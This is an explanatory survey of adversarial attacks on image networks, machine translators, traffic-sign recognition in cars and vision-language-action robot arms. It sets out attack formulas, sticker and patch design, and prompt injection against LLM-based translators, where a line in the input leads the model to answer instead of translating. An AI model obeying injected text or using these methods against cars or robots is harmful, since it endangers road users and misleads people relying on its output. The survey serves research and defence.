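# Adversarial attacks on robots and translation systems

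## How a small change to an input can change what a machine does

An adversarial input is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong output or one the attacker has chosen. The alteration, called a perturbation, may be a faint pattern added to a photograph, a sticker on an object, a few swapped letters in a sentence, or noise mixed into a recording of speech. Most of the theory grew out of work on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, because their errors are easy to count. Robots and translation systems have the same weakness because a robot that navigates by camera depends on an image network, and a machine translator is a neural network that turns text or sound into text.

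Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave such inputs their usual name, "adversarial examples". For every network and image they tested, they found a barely visible change that made the network mislabel the image. In one series, they altered photographs of various things until AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every one an ostrich. These results contradicted the common assumption that a network that labels an image correctly will also correctly label any image that looks practically identical.

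### The attacker's problem

Write x for the input, y for the correct output and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model's output on x fits y. Training lowers the loss, and an attacker tries to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attack as a maximisation over a set S of allowed perturbations δ:

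maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

For images, S usually holds every δ that changes no pixel by more than a small amount ε, which mathematicians write as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. This is an untargeted attack, since any wrong output will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks an output y* and searches for the perturbation that brings the model closest to it:

minimise L(θ, x + δ, y*) over all δ in S

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) applies both formulas to models that take in text, images and sound together, with a separate limit for each kind of input. Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that produces it.

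The limit ε is a rough stand-in for "a person would not notice". An adversarial patch is an image, such as a printed sticker, placed or displayed where the camera will see it. It covers only a small part of the view, but it can exceed ε and change that part completely.

The set S is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute with them. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing of the model at all. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Of the 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box, and the rest grey-box or a mixture. An attack success rate (the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal, as each study defines it) means little unless the attacker's access is also reported, because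 a 90 per cent rate against a model whose parameters the attacker has is a different finding from the same rate against a closed commercial product.

### Following the gradient

A white-box attacker can work out which pixels to change by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. The gradient contains one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but it holds the input fixed and measures how the loss changes with the parameters, while the attacker does the reverse.

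Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, raising the pixel by ε where the sign is positive and lowering it by ε where it is negative. As long as the loss is approximately linear, changing every pixel by the full ε works best, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and every pixel contributes a little. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with y* and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

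Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image network, gave to a photograph by altering each pixel by at most ε = 0.007, about the smallest brightness step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits, so the network's wrong labels count as errors.

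The one-step method trusts a gradient that is accurate only close to the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated-step version, takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and goes on:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The projection Π moves the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the allowed set. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, this means clipping any pixel that has changed by more than the limit. To test whether the result depends on the starting point, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed set for each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final loss values were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that there might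 be isolated perturbations with much higher loss that gradient methods would not find.

Nobody can try every perturbation in S, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs on which all of them fail. The resulting robustness figure is an upper bound on the true robustness, and a stronger attack can lower it later.

### Attacks without the model

A black-box attacker has no access to the target model's gradient. They can instead query the model many times and estimate from its outputs which changes to the input help the attack. They can also use transfer, which means building the adversarial input against another model they can access and then using it on the target.

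Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer in their first experiments by building adversarial digits against one small network and testing them on others. Digits built against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused errors in 20.3% of cases on a network with two layers of 100 units, and in 6.6% of cases in the opposite direction. By comparison, larger random noise caused no errors on either network. Transfer between simple linear classifiers was as high as 87.1%.

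*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also uses "transfer" to describe an input that fools models built with different machine-learning techniques, or models that do different tasks, such as outlining objects and detecting them. Transfer lets people attack systems whose inner workings they cannot see. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) used substitute models to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. But transfer rates vary enormously with the pair of models, so a high rate between two laboratory networks is weak evidence that an attack would transfer to a product with a different design.

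### Ten thousand small changes

A simple model shows how changes too small to notice can determine an output. The model takes an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies each pixel by a weight, and adds up the products. It labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero and "not a cat" if it is below. In this example, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each pixel by 0.02, which is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

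The attacker who wants a lower score darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then moves the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 in the same direction, and all of them together move it by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

A picture that scored a comfortable 1.5 as a cat now scores −0.5.

If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, the individual effects are the same size but mostly cancel out. A sum of n random plus-or-minus terms is typically √n times the size of one term, which here is √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, so the picture still scores about 1.5. The earlier change altered each pixel by exactly as much as this one but had a hundred times the effect.

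The gap widens as the image gets larger. With 40,000 pixels and the same weights, the aligned change shifts the score by 8 and the random one by about 0.04. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general size of the aligned shift as εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n even though no pixel changes more than before.

Real networks also withstand random noise better than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues covered digits with random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The fact that a system works in rain, in glare and with a cheap sensor is therefore little evidence that it will withstand an attack.

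### Why such inputs exist

Goodfellow and colleagues took this arithmetic as the explanation. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train, so many small aligned effects can add up much as they do in the toy model. The success of the one-step method supports this view, since the method treats the network as linear and still works. The view could also explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights, a direction that misleads one will tend to mislead another. In a test of this idea, a deep network and a simple linear classifier gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time when both misclassified an adversarial digit.

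The linear explanation has gaps, and its proposers acknowledged that it did not cover all the errors that carry over between models. If networks were as close to linear as it supposes, repeating the attack step should help little, yet Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that repeated-step attacks clearly beat one-step attacks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. A common type of network consists of many linear pieces joined at edges, and the paper found many such pieces between an image and its adversarial version, packed more densely than in random directions. This refutes the strict claim that the network is linear around the image. It is weaker evidence against the looser claim that small effects add up, which requires only that most of them keep their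 direction between the two images.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, so that f helps to predict the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each input. Many features may be useful but not robust. These are real patterns in the pictures, but they are too faint for people to see, and a tiny change can reverse them. A network is trained only for accuracy, so it will use them.

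In one experiment, researchers took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and perturbed each picture until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class. They then relabelled the picture with that wrong class. To a person, the new labels look like mistakes, with dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right when the wrong classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling all dogs as cats. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. The perturbations must have contained something that also helps to classify real pictures.

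Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that visible cues had slipped into the perturbations in the random-draw version and accounted for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. Such cues less easily explain the fixed-rule result, because in that version they point to the wrong class and would lower the score. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other models and from which a network can learn nothing useful. Fragile features therefore cause some adversarial inputs but not all, as Ilyas and colleagues also say. Their account is strongest on transfer between models, because the kinds of network that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also the ones that the original adversarial images fooled most often.

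Salvatore and colleagues, writing in March 2026, see no consensus on why small changes can fool a network, and offer a geometric explanation. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set of all images assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence spreads through about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of the image space, while real photographs of a class vary along only 10 to 20. The "cat" region fills so much of the space that every other picture lies close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, as the theory predicts. This is only a correlation, and the argument that size causes fragility rests on a simplified model. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also attributes the fragility to high dimension, and extends the geometric argument to targeted attacks.

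In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that networks are vulnerable because of how they store information. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features overlap. An attacker can then change many overlapping features slightly, and these changes can add up to a large change in the feature that matters, much as small input changes add up in the toy model. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis showed that changing the overlap affects robustness and that changing robustness affects the overlap. In a realistic image network, they showed only that training for robustness is associated with less overlap, which they had to measure indirectly.

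### Why text is harder to attack

All of this assumes an input that an attacker can change by tiny amounts, such as an image or a sound recording, which are both lists of numbers. Text can't be changed this way because no word is 2% of the way from "cat" to "dog".

A language model turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers. But *Elephant in the Room* (2020) notes that after a step along the gradient, the altered vector may not correspond to any word. Translation websites also accept only text, so an attacker can't enter a vector directly. In most attacks on text, the attacker therefore searches for a harmful change by proposing candidates, such as a synonym or a swapped letter, running each through the model, keeping the one that does the most damage, and repeating.

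The size limit is also a problem for text. A limit on pixel changes roughly matches what people can see, but the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) gives the example of inserting "not", which adds one word and can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A system that then produces the opposite translation has translated correctly. To show that an attack on text succeeded, researchers have to show that the correct output stayed the same (or changed in a known way) while the model's output went wrong. A good deal of the argument about published results is over whether they meet this standard. Readers also notice odd words and spellings far more readily than odd pixels. According to the same paper, attacks on language models were less effective, as of 2021, than attacks on images or sound.

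### How a translator produces its output

A neural machine translation (NMT) system is a network trained on pairs of sentences in two languages. It cuts the source sentence x into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an encoder turns these into vectors. A decoder then writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source and whatever it has written so far; the system picks one, appends it and continues until it picks a special end token. The probability of a whole translation y₁, y₂, …, y_T is the product of the steps:

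p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)

Each token the model outputs becomes part of the context for the next, so a perturbation that changes one early token can change every token after it. The loss the attacker optimizes is a sum over tokens. A targeted attack may try to produce a specific sentence or just one specific word.

LLM-based translation uses a large language model, a network trained to continue text of all kinds. The model also writes token by token, but it receives the source sentence as part of a longer prompt. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, describe the usual setup. The software inserts the user's text into a template containing an instruction to translate, and perhaps some worked examples, then sends the filled template to the model as a single sequence of tokens.

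To measure damage, researchers often use BLEU, a score that compares a translation with a reference translation by a person. For n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. Then

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score. Suppose the reference is "the train leaves at nine in the evening" and the system writes "the train leaves at ten in the evening". The four shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, their product is 1/16, and the score is 0.5, or 50 on the usual scale of 100. The passenger misses the train. "The evening train departs at nine" would be fine for the passenger, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference and scores zero. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, which evens out such accidents, but the score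 still measures shared wording. A large fall in BLEU after an attack shows that the output has moved away from the reference; whether the meaning suffered, and how, takes a look at the sentences.

### Misreading and obeying

An attack can make a machine fail in two different ways. The model may misread its input, for example by mistaking one road sign for another or translating a word as if it were a different word. Or it may read the input correctly but obey it when it shouldn't. Prompt injection causes this second kind of failure by placing text in the material to be processed that the model follows as an instruction. Miceli-Barone and Sun, for instance, put a line before a question telling the system to answer the question instead of translating it. A system that complies has understood the words but failed to treat them as text to translate.

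Jain and colleagues similarly distinguish between attacks on a model's integrity, which make its output incorrect, and attacks that take control of its behaviour. Of their 65 studies, 20 fall under integrity and 14 under control. The two categories can overlap in practice, because an attacker may hide a command in an image or a sound clip, using a perturbation in place of a written sentence.

To cause a misreading, an attacker usually needs a gradient, a substitute model or a long search, and the change should escape human notice or look harmless. An injected instruction can be plainly visible, and writing it may take no knowledge of the model. The attacker needs a place to put the text where the system will process it, such as a web page or a sign in front of a camera. BLEU does not distinguish a misreading from an obeyed instruction, because a garbled translation and an answer in place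 of a translation both score badly.

The two kinds of attack also do not threaten every system equally. A conventional neural machine translation (NMT) system is exposed mainly to misreading, because it has learned only to map sentences to sentences and has no instruction to override. A translator built on a large language model can be made to misread its input or to disregard its instructions. A robot that runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, is potentially open to both attacks too.

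## Stickers on traffic signs, from the laboratory to production cars

Traffic signs became the standard test of whether an attacker can make a machine misread a physical object. An attacker can alter a sign without touching the car, and a wrong reading could hurt someone. Signs are also harder to attack than image files, because a sign looks different in every frame that a moving car's camera records.

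### A stop sign read as a speed limit

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tried to make a neural network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The conference version appeared in 2018, and much of the later work on signs builds on the paper.

The researchers trained two classifiers instead of attacking a carmaker's software. LISA-CNN, a small network, classified the 17 most common signs in an American collection and got 91% of its test images right. GTSRB-CNN was trained on a German collection in which the researchers had replaced the German stop signs with American ones, and it got 95.7% right. The attack was white-box and targeted, and it aimed to make each network report a particular speed limit.

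They tried three designs for the stop sign. One was a full-size poster of a stop sign with a faint pattern across its face. The other two were sets of stickers for a real sign, one shaped like graffiti and the other cut as plain black and white blocks. To decide where to put the blocks, they first let the algorithm alter the whole face of the sign while penalising it for changing many pixels. The changes were concentrated in the areas where the network was most sensitive, so they put the blocks there.

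For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. A photograph counted as a success only if the network classified the sign as the chosen speed limit and had correctly classified a clean sign from the same position. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 miles an hour and ran the network on every tenth frame.

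| Design | Network | Chosen label | Stationary success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

Each success rate from the stationary tests is based on only 15 photographs, so 66.7% means ten successes. The graffiti design's five failures all came at ten feet or less. Some successes were also narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with black and white stickers a probability of 0.37 of being a speed limit sign and 0.31 of being a stop sign.

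The researchers also cropped every image by hand, so the sign sat in the frame much as it had when the algorithm designed the stickers. With looser, partly random crops, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The networks still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. The researchers wrote in their FAQ that "this attack would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving ..." as quoted in Fleet Management Weekly's *Researchers Show Simple Stickers Trick Self-Driving Cars* (2017).

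### Designing for every view at once

A perturbation computed for a single image file usually fails on a real sign. The camera's distance and angle to the sign change from frame to frame, and the light changes with the hour and the weather. The background also changes as the car moves, and the attacker can't alter it. A camera may not register a very faint pattern, and a printer can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show.

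*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker picks a range of conditions T, such as rotations, changes of size and changes of brightness, and looks for one perturbation that works well on average over all of them. In the notation of the previous section, a targeted attack becomes

minimise E[L(θ, t(x + δ), y*)] over δ, with E[d(t(x + δ), t(x))] ≤ ε

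Here t is one transformation drawn at random from T, and E is the average over all draws. The distance d compares the altered and clean signs after both have gone through the same transformation, so the limit ε applies to what a viewer would see rather than to the file.

Nobody can compute the average over infinitely many views, so the attacker estimates it. At each step, they draw a few transformations t₁, …, t_k, apply each to the altered sign and run the network on the results. They then trace each loss back through the network and through the transformation to the pixels of the original design, and average the gradients:

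∇ ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇_δ L(θ, tᵢ(x + δ), y*)

They take a small step against this gradient, which lowers the loss, then draw new transformations and repeat. They can only use transformations through which they can compute a gradient, such as rotation, scaling and added noise. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes how the method's inventors also applied it to the surface of three-dimensional objects, which they then printed and photographed from different sides.

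An invented example with two neighbouring pixels shows what the averaging does. Suppose that, up close, brightening the left pixel by one unit raises the score of the attacker's label by 3, and brightening the right pixel by one unit lowers it by 1. An attack built for this view alone brightens the left pixel by ε and darkens the right one by ε, which raises the score by 4ε. From further away, the camera merges the two into a single pixel with their average brightness, and each unit of increase in that average raises the score by 4. The two changes cancel in the average, so the attack gains nothing.

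In the distant view, each original pixel contributes half of the merged one, so its gradient is 2. Averaging the near and far gradients gives (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 for the left pixel and (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 for the right. Both averages are positive, so the attacker brightens both pixels, gaining 2ε from nearby and 4ε from far away. The attack is half as strong as before at close range, but it now works at both distances. The same trade-off favours broad patches of colour over fine grain.

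Eykholt and colleagues built their stickers on the same principle, with additions for real objects:

minimise λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[L(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), y*)] over δ

The mask M is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the perturbation to the sticker area. The weight λ sets how strongly the method favours small changes. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign under some condition, and Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in that picture. The non-printability score (NPS) takes each colour in the design, multiplies together its distances from all the colours the printer can produce, and adds up the products. A printable colour matches one of the printer's colours, so that distance is zero, its product is zero, and it adds nothing to the score.

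They took many of the images xᵢ from real photographs, because simulated rotations and lighting may miss physical effects. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) reports such an effect in attacks that placed an infrared display in front of signs. The red of a real stop sign differed from the simulated red because of reflections and the camera's white balance. Many of the classifiers tested still read both a stop sign and a 30 km/h sign as "No Vehicles" at distances of 5 to 20 metres.

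### From classifiers to detectors

A sign classifier only has to name a sign in a picture that already contains one, but a car needs a detector, which has to find and name the sign in a whole street scene, again and again as the sign grows in the frame. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon raised this objection to the sticker experiment. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts how one group claimed that physical attacks would not survive realistic conditions, demonstrations then showed that some did, and later evidence showed that those same attacks failed on leading detectors.

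Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method fooled a detector, without the sign having to be cropped from the image first. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then claimed the first successful attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, using altered speed limit signs and no access to the car's model. The result showed that such an attack was possible, but not how many cars it would work on.

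Newer image networks are still vulnerable. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a real 35 mph sign with two printed bars stuck on it, designed using the method of Eykholt and colleagues. Four current networks, each shown the sign from four distances, classified it correctly in 6 of 16 cases, compared with 12 of 16 for versions trained with the paper's defence. However, all the photographs were taken from less than five metres away, where a car travelling at 35 mph has little time to respond.

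### Tests on production cars

UC Irvine (2025) announced what its researchers called the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer car brands. Ningfei Wang and colleagues took three representative attack designs from the research literature and printed them as multicoloured stickers. They tested both hiding attacks, which make a car miss a real stop or speed limit sign, and spoofing attacks, which make it recognise a sign that isn't there.

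The stickers' effects varied between vehicles, hiding signs from some cars and making others detect signs that did not exist. The university's announcement emphasises that the attacks are cheap, requiring only a graphics card, a colour printer and free software. However, overall success rates across the commercial systems were much lower than the researchers had expected from earlier papers. A high success rate on an open detector or one maker's car is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another maker's car.

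The researchers trace much of the shortfall to a design they call spatial memorisation, which is common in commercial systems. Once the car recognises a sign, it keeps the sign in memory even if later frames no longer show it. Wang said this makes hiding a sign harder but makes spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

Suppose a car captures 20 frames as it approaches a sign, and one sighting is enough for it to remember the sign. An attacker who hides a real sign in 70% of frames, each independently of the others, hides it in all 20 with a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. Under the same assumption, a fake sign that fools the network in only 10% of frames is accepted at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so errors come in runs, and a system may require several sightings before it accepts a sign. These complications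 change the numbers, but the car's memory still helps an attacker who fakes a sign more than one who hides a sign. A success rate per frame, which most of the older papers report, therefore can't simply be read as a success rate against a car.

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues focused on spoofing. They used an image generator to design pictures that look like street art or a logo to a person but like a traffic sign to a detector. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

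They built the pictures against one open detector, YOLO v5, and printed them as posters 60 cm across. In outdoor filming at up to 30 metres, the model detected the chosen sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The fake stop sign did worst at night, at 47.8%. Six other detectors also recognised it as a stop sign in 64% to 100% of daylight frames. In a simulated comparison, an older attack that adjusts individual pixels scored 98.6% on the detector it was built for, but between 0.5% and 20.4% on seven others. That drop may partly explain the disappointing results on real cars, since an attacker rarely has the carmaker's model.

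The researchers then drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times for each arrangement, on a sunny afternoon. After every pass they moved the car away and cleared its memory of the sign. One car could not recognise stop signs, so the tests used fake 5 km/h limit and "Children Crossing" signs. The cars displayed the fake sign in 97% of passes.

This is strong evidence that the attacks transfer to commercial systems, but it covers only what the car displays. A passenger in the back seat watched the dashboard and the central screen, and a pass counted as a success if the sign appeared on either. Nobody measured whether the car slowed down. The study tested two vehicles in good weather, and it is not independent of the earlier study because Wang worked on both.

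The posters were also noticeable. The attacker wants people not to see a real sign, and only 21% of the 121 people who judged the images thought that a stop-sign fake contained one. But only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life.

### From a misread sign to a dangerous car

A detector's output passes through more software before the car brakes. A tracker links detections across frames, so that a sign missed in one frame does not disappear, and a planner decides when to brake. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors still work after these steps.

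Researchers printed the attacked signs, filmed them from where a car would see them, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then fed those detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and a controller, and ran it ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour. The strongest attack had a 71.2% success rate against its detector, but no attack made the simulated car run the stop sign.

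The reason is that the tracker registered the sign while the car still had room to stop. At 30 miles an hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. One of the attacks cut detection sharply beyond 20 metres, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames.

The 71.2% figure also overstates the stickers' effect. It is the average share of frames in which the detector, YOLO v2, missed the sign, taken over nine distance bands out to 45 metres. YOLO v2 could not detect even a clean stop sign beyond 20 metres. The same average for the clean sign, calculated from the paper's detection rates, is 66.4%. The stickers account for the remaining five points or so, nearly all within 10 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

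Tracking does not make cars safe from such attacks. Wang and colleagues found that the attackers had optimised over the wrong conditions. In expectation over transformations, their T did not match the views a camera records as a car approaches a sign, and it ignored where the car has to brake. A sign's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so an attacker who samples sizes evenly between those at 45 and 4 metres takes half the samples from closer than about 7.4 metres, where a car at 30 miles an hour can no longer stop in time. When the researchers redesigned the attacks around the braking distance, violations in the simulator rose by around 70%, which must mean percentage points, since the base was zero.

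Spoofing gets through the same pipeline more easily. Ma and colleagues ran their fake stop sign in a driving simulator, and the car made an unnecessary stop in all ten runs. Three older designs caused no stops. The researchers examined one of them more closely and found that it fooled the detector only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. The result depended on the attack's range, as it did with the hiding attacks.

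Some cars only show the driver a symbol when they recognise a traffic sign, while others act on the sign. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) recorded how a production Tesla responded to stop signs at ordinary junctions in four Wisconsin cities. The study confirms that cars on sale can brake in response to signs, but the researchers did not alter any signs, so it does not measure how easily someone could abuse this.

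The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, an article mainly about signs whose wording a machine obeys, argues that hiding a stop sign has limited effect because the car will still sense cross traffic and brake. That is reasonable, but only if the other vehicle is visible early enough. A map that records stop signs could also make up for one the camera misses, and an attentive driver would still recognize a stop sign with a few stickers on it.

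These safeguards do much less against a fake sign. Other sensors may show an empty road, but that is no reason for the car to ignore a stop sign. Nor can the car dismiss a sign because its map doesn't list it, since roadworks often add real ones. A driver can override the car, but only after it has begun to brake. Ma and colleagues give the example of a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway, where sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision. On present evidence, a false sign is the more credible danger, though the unneeded stops have so far happened only in simulation. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for tests on physical hardware in which the vehicle's response affects what its camera sees next.

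## A printed patch that misdirects a robot arm

Unlike a car, a robot arm that runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA) has no separate tracker or planner between the camera and the motors, so an attacker who can change what the camera sees may be able to misdirect the arm.

### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

Most of the published attacks target OpenVLA, a freely available model with seven billion parameters. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the model in four parts. A vision encoder turns the camera image into a list of vectors, and a projector converts these into tokens that a language model can process. The language model processes the image tokens together with the instruction's tokens, for example "put the carrot on the plate". An action head then turns the result into a command for the arm. The arm carries out the command, the camera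 takes another picture, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the time runs out.

Each command consists of seven numbers:

A = [Δx, Δy, Δz, Δrx, Δry, Δrz, gripper]

The first three numbers move the hand along the three axes of space, the next three rotate it, and the last opens or closes the gripper. A language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't output every possible decimal number. OpenVLA therefore divides the allowed range of each movement into 256 equal bins and picks one, which other software converts back into a distance or an angle. This turns moving an arm into a classification problem, so gradient attacks designed for image classifiers work here with little change.

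Suppose the hand can move up to 32 mm to the left or right in one step. The range is 64 mm, so each of the 256 bins covers 0.25 mm. The correct movement is 10 mm to the right, which is bin 168 if the numbering starts from 0 at the far left. A model that picks bin 169 moves the hand 0.25 mm too far, and the task will almost certainly still succeed. A model that picks bin 0 moves the hand 32 mm to the left, 42 mm from where it should be. Each mistake would add one to a classifier's error count.

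Small errors can still add up. Say a patch shifts the choice by eight bins, which adds 2 mm per step. A model that sees its hand off course will try to correct it. If it removes half the existing offset at every step while the patch adds another 2 mm, the offset e follows

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ/2 + 2

and goes from 2 to 3 to 3.5 mm before levelling off at 4 mm. But if the patch also stops the model from noticing the offset, nothing is removed, and after 20 steps the hand is 40 mm off and closes beside the cup. Random camera noise pushes the hand one way and then the other. A patch stays in view for the whole task and can push the same way every time.

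### Three ways to spoil a movement

Taowen Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed attacks around this structure. The study appeared at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, and nearly all later researchers on the subject compare their work with it.

For comparison, they adapted an ordinary attack on classifiers, which only makes the correct bin less probable. A neighbouring bin satisfies that objective, although it barely moves the arm. Their first untargeted objective therefore aims for the greatest distance. For each movement it takes whichever end of the allowed range lies further from the correct value, which in the illustration is 32 mm to the left. The attacker can't compute a useful gradient through a hard choice of one bin, so the method uses the average of all bins, weighted by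 the model's probabilities:

y_soft = Σ p_b · v_b

minimise (y_soft − y_far)²

Here p_b is the probability the model gives to bin b, v_b is the bin's position in the range, and y_far is the far end of the range. As the attack shifts probability towards distant bins, y_soft moves smoothly towards y_far.

The second untargeted objective looks at the three position numbers together, as an arrow in space. With a for the correct arrow and a′ for the arrow under attack, the attacker minimises

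α · cos(a′, a) + β / ‖a′ − a‖

The cosine is 1 when both arrows point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the first term turns the hand away from its path. The second term shrinks as the arrows move apart. The targeted objective raises the probability of a bin the attacker has picked. In the main tests, that bin represented zero movement in the chosen dimension.

For each objective, the researchers optimised a single square patch, covering about 5% of the image, over many recorded scenes. They applied expectation over transformation by rotating and skewing the patch at random during optimisation. They then tested the patches in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or a book in a rack. Four versions of OpenVLA, each tuned for one group, attempted every task 50 times. The researchers made some patches using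 a model trained in the simulator and others using the general OpenVLA model, which was trained on footage of real robots. They label results for the second kind "physical", but they ran these tests in the simulator too.

| Patch, attacking all three position numbers | Failure rate, patch built on simulator-trained model | Failure rate, patch built on model trained on real footage |
|---|---|---|
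| No patch | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary classifier attack | 99.5% | 78.8% |
| Greatest distance | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong direction | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Targeted, no movement | 100% | 86.6% |

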